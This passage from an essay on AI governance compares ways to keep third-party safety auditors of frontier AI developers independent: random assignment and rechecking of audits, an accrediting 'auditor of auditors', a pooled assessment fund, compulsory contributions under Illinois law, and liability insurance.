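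Someone has to catch softened reports, whoever assigns the auditors. Suppose a second team rechecks some audits and spots softening half the time. To make softening unprofitable, the team has to recheck at least 52% of audits if developers choose their auditors, but only 12% if auditors are assigned at random. For six developers, random assignment reduces the average from about three rechecks a year to fewer than one, which matters because the field has few qualified people.

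Five firms that recheck each other could also tacitly agree to go easy on one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. It would be modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Such a body could randomly choose which audits to recheck. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors more often repeat tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold. Those tests deserve a second look, but an auditor who can predict which results others will check has little reason to be careful with the rest.

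The forum also warns that a recheck may need a nearly identical version of the model, full records of the original tests and a lot of computing time. A law could require developers to preserve the model and the records, but the model's answers would still vary by chance. The larger difficulty is that two honest auditors can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough. Rechecking would therefore catch an auditor who skipped the tests more easily than one who decided every close call in the client's favor.

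### A fund that chooses as well as pays

Tech Policy Press published a proposal in 2025 under which AI developers would no longer choose or directly pay their own assessors. Companies would instead pay into an assessment fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, including data centres. At the time, that would have been $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

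This comes closer to the Gujarat reform than any of the current rules do, but the contributions are voluntary. A developer that dislikes an assessor's report can't dismiss the assessor, but it can threaten to leave the fund, which would suffer from losing one of its few large contributors. The Health Effects Institute has operated with this kind of risk for decades, but its two main funders want different things, whereas AI developers may all want lighter reviews even though they compete with each other.

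A law could remove the threat by making the contribution compulsory. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running its Act, so it has a way to collect the money. Legislators would need to let the state spend that money on audits and replace the rule that each developer hires its own auditor with one that has the state assign them. The state could then become the interested party if it wanted to attract AI companies. Assigning auditors at random would limit both its influence and the developers'.

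### Putting an insurer's money at risk

The Institute for Law & AI agrees that verifiers whom developers choose and pay have an incentive to be lenient. It would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would assess the risk and have to pay if they underestimated it, unlike credit rating agencies, which don't cover investors' losses.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage for which its developer is liable. Insuring the developer against that liability has an expected cost of $10 million a year. If the insurer accepts an optimistic assessment that the chance is 0.5% and charges $5 million, it will lose an average of $5 million a year. The developer can still shop around, and the lowest price may come from the insurer that has underestimated the risk the most. But that insurer bears the loss, so it has a reason to hire a strict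 evaluator.

The incentive is weaker for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a claim, and the managers who set the price may have collected their bonuses and left by then. An insurer with only $200 million to pay claims would cover at most a fifth of the damage before going bankrupt, so it has less reason to worry about the rest. Regulators could require more capital, but that would make the insurance more expensive and leave fewer companies able to offer it. The Tech Policy Press article also says insurance has a role, but warns that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because one failure could cause harm around the world.

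Insurers also care only about harm that courts will make the developer pay for. If victims can't prove that a model caused their losses, the insurer has no reason to charge for that risk. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, provable harms than to the catastrophes Illinois wants auditors to look for, which start at $1 billion in damage or 50 serious casualties.
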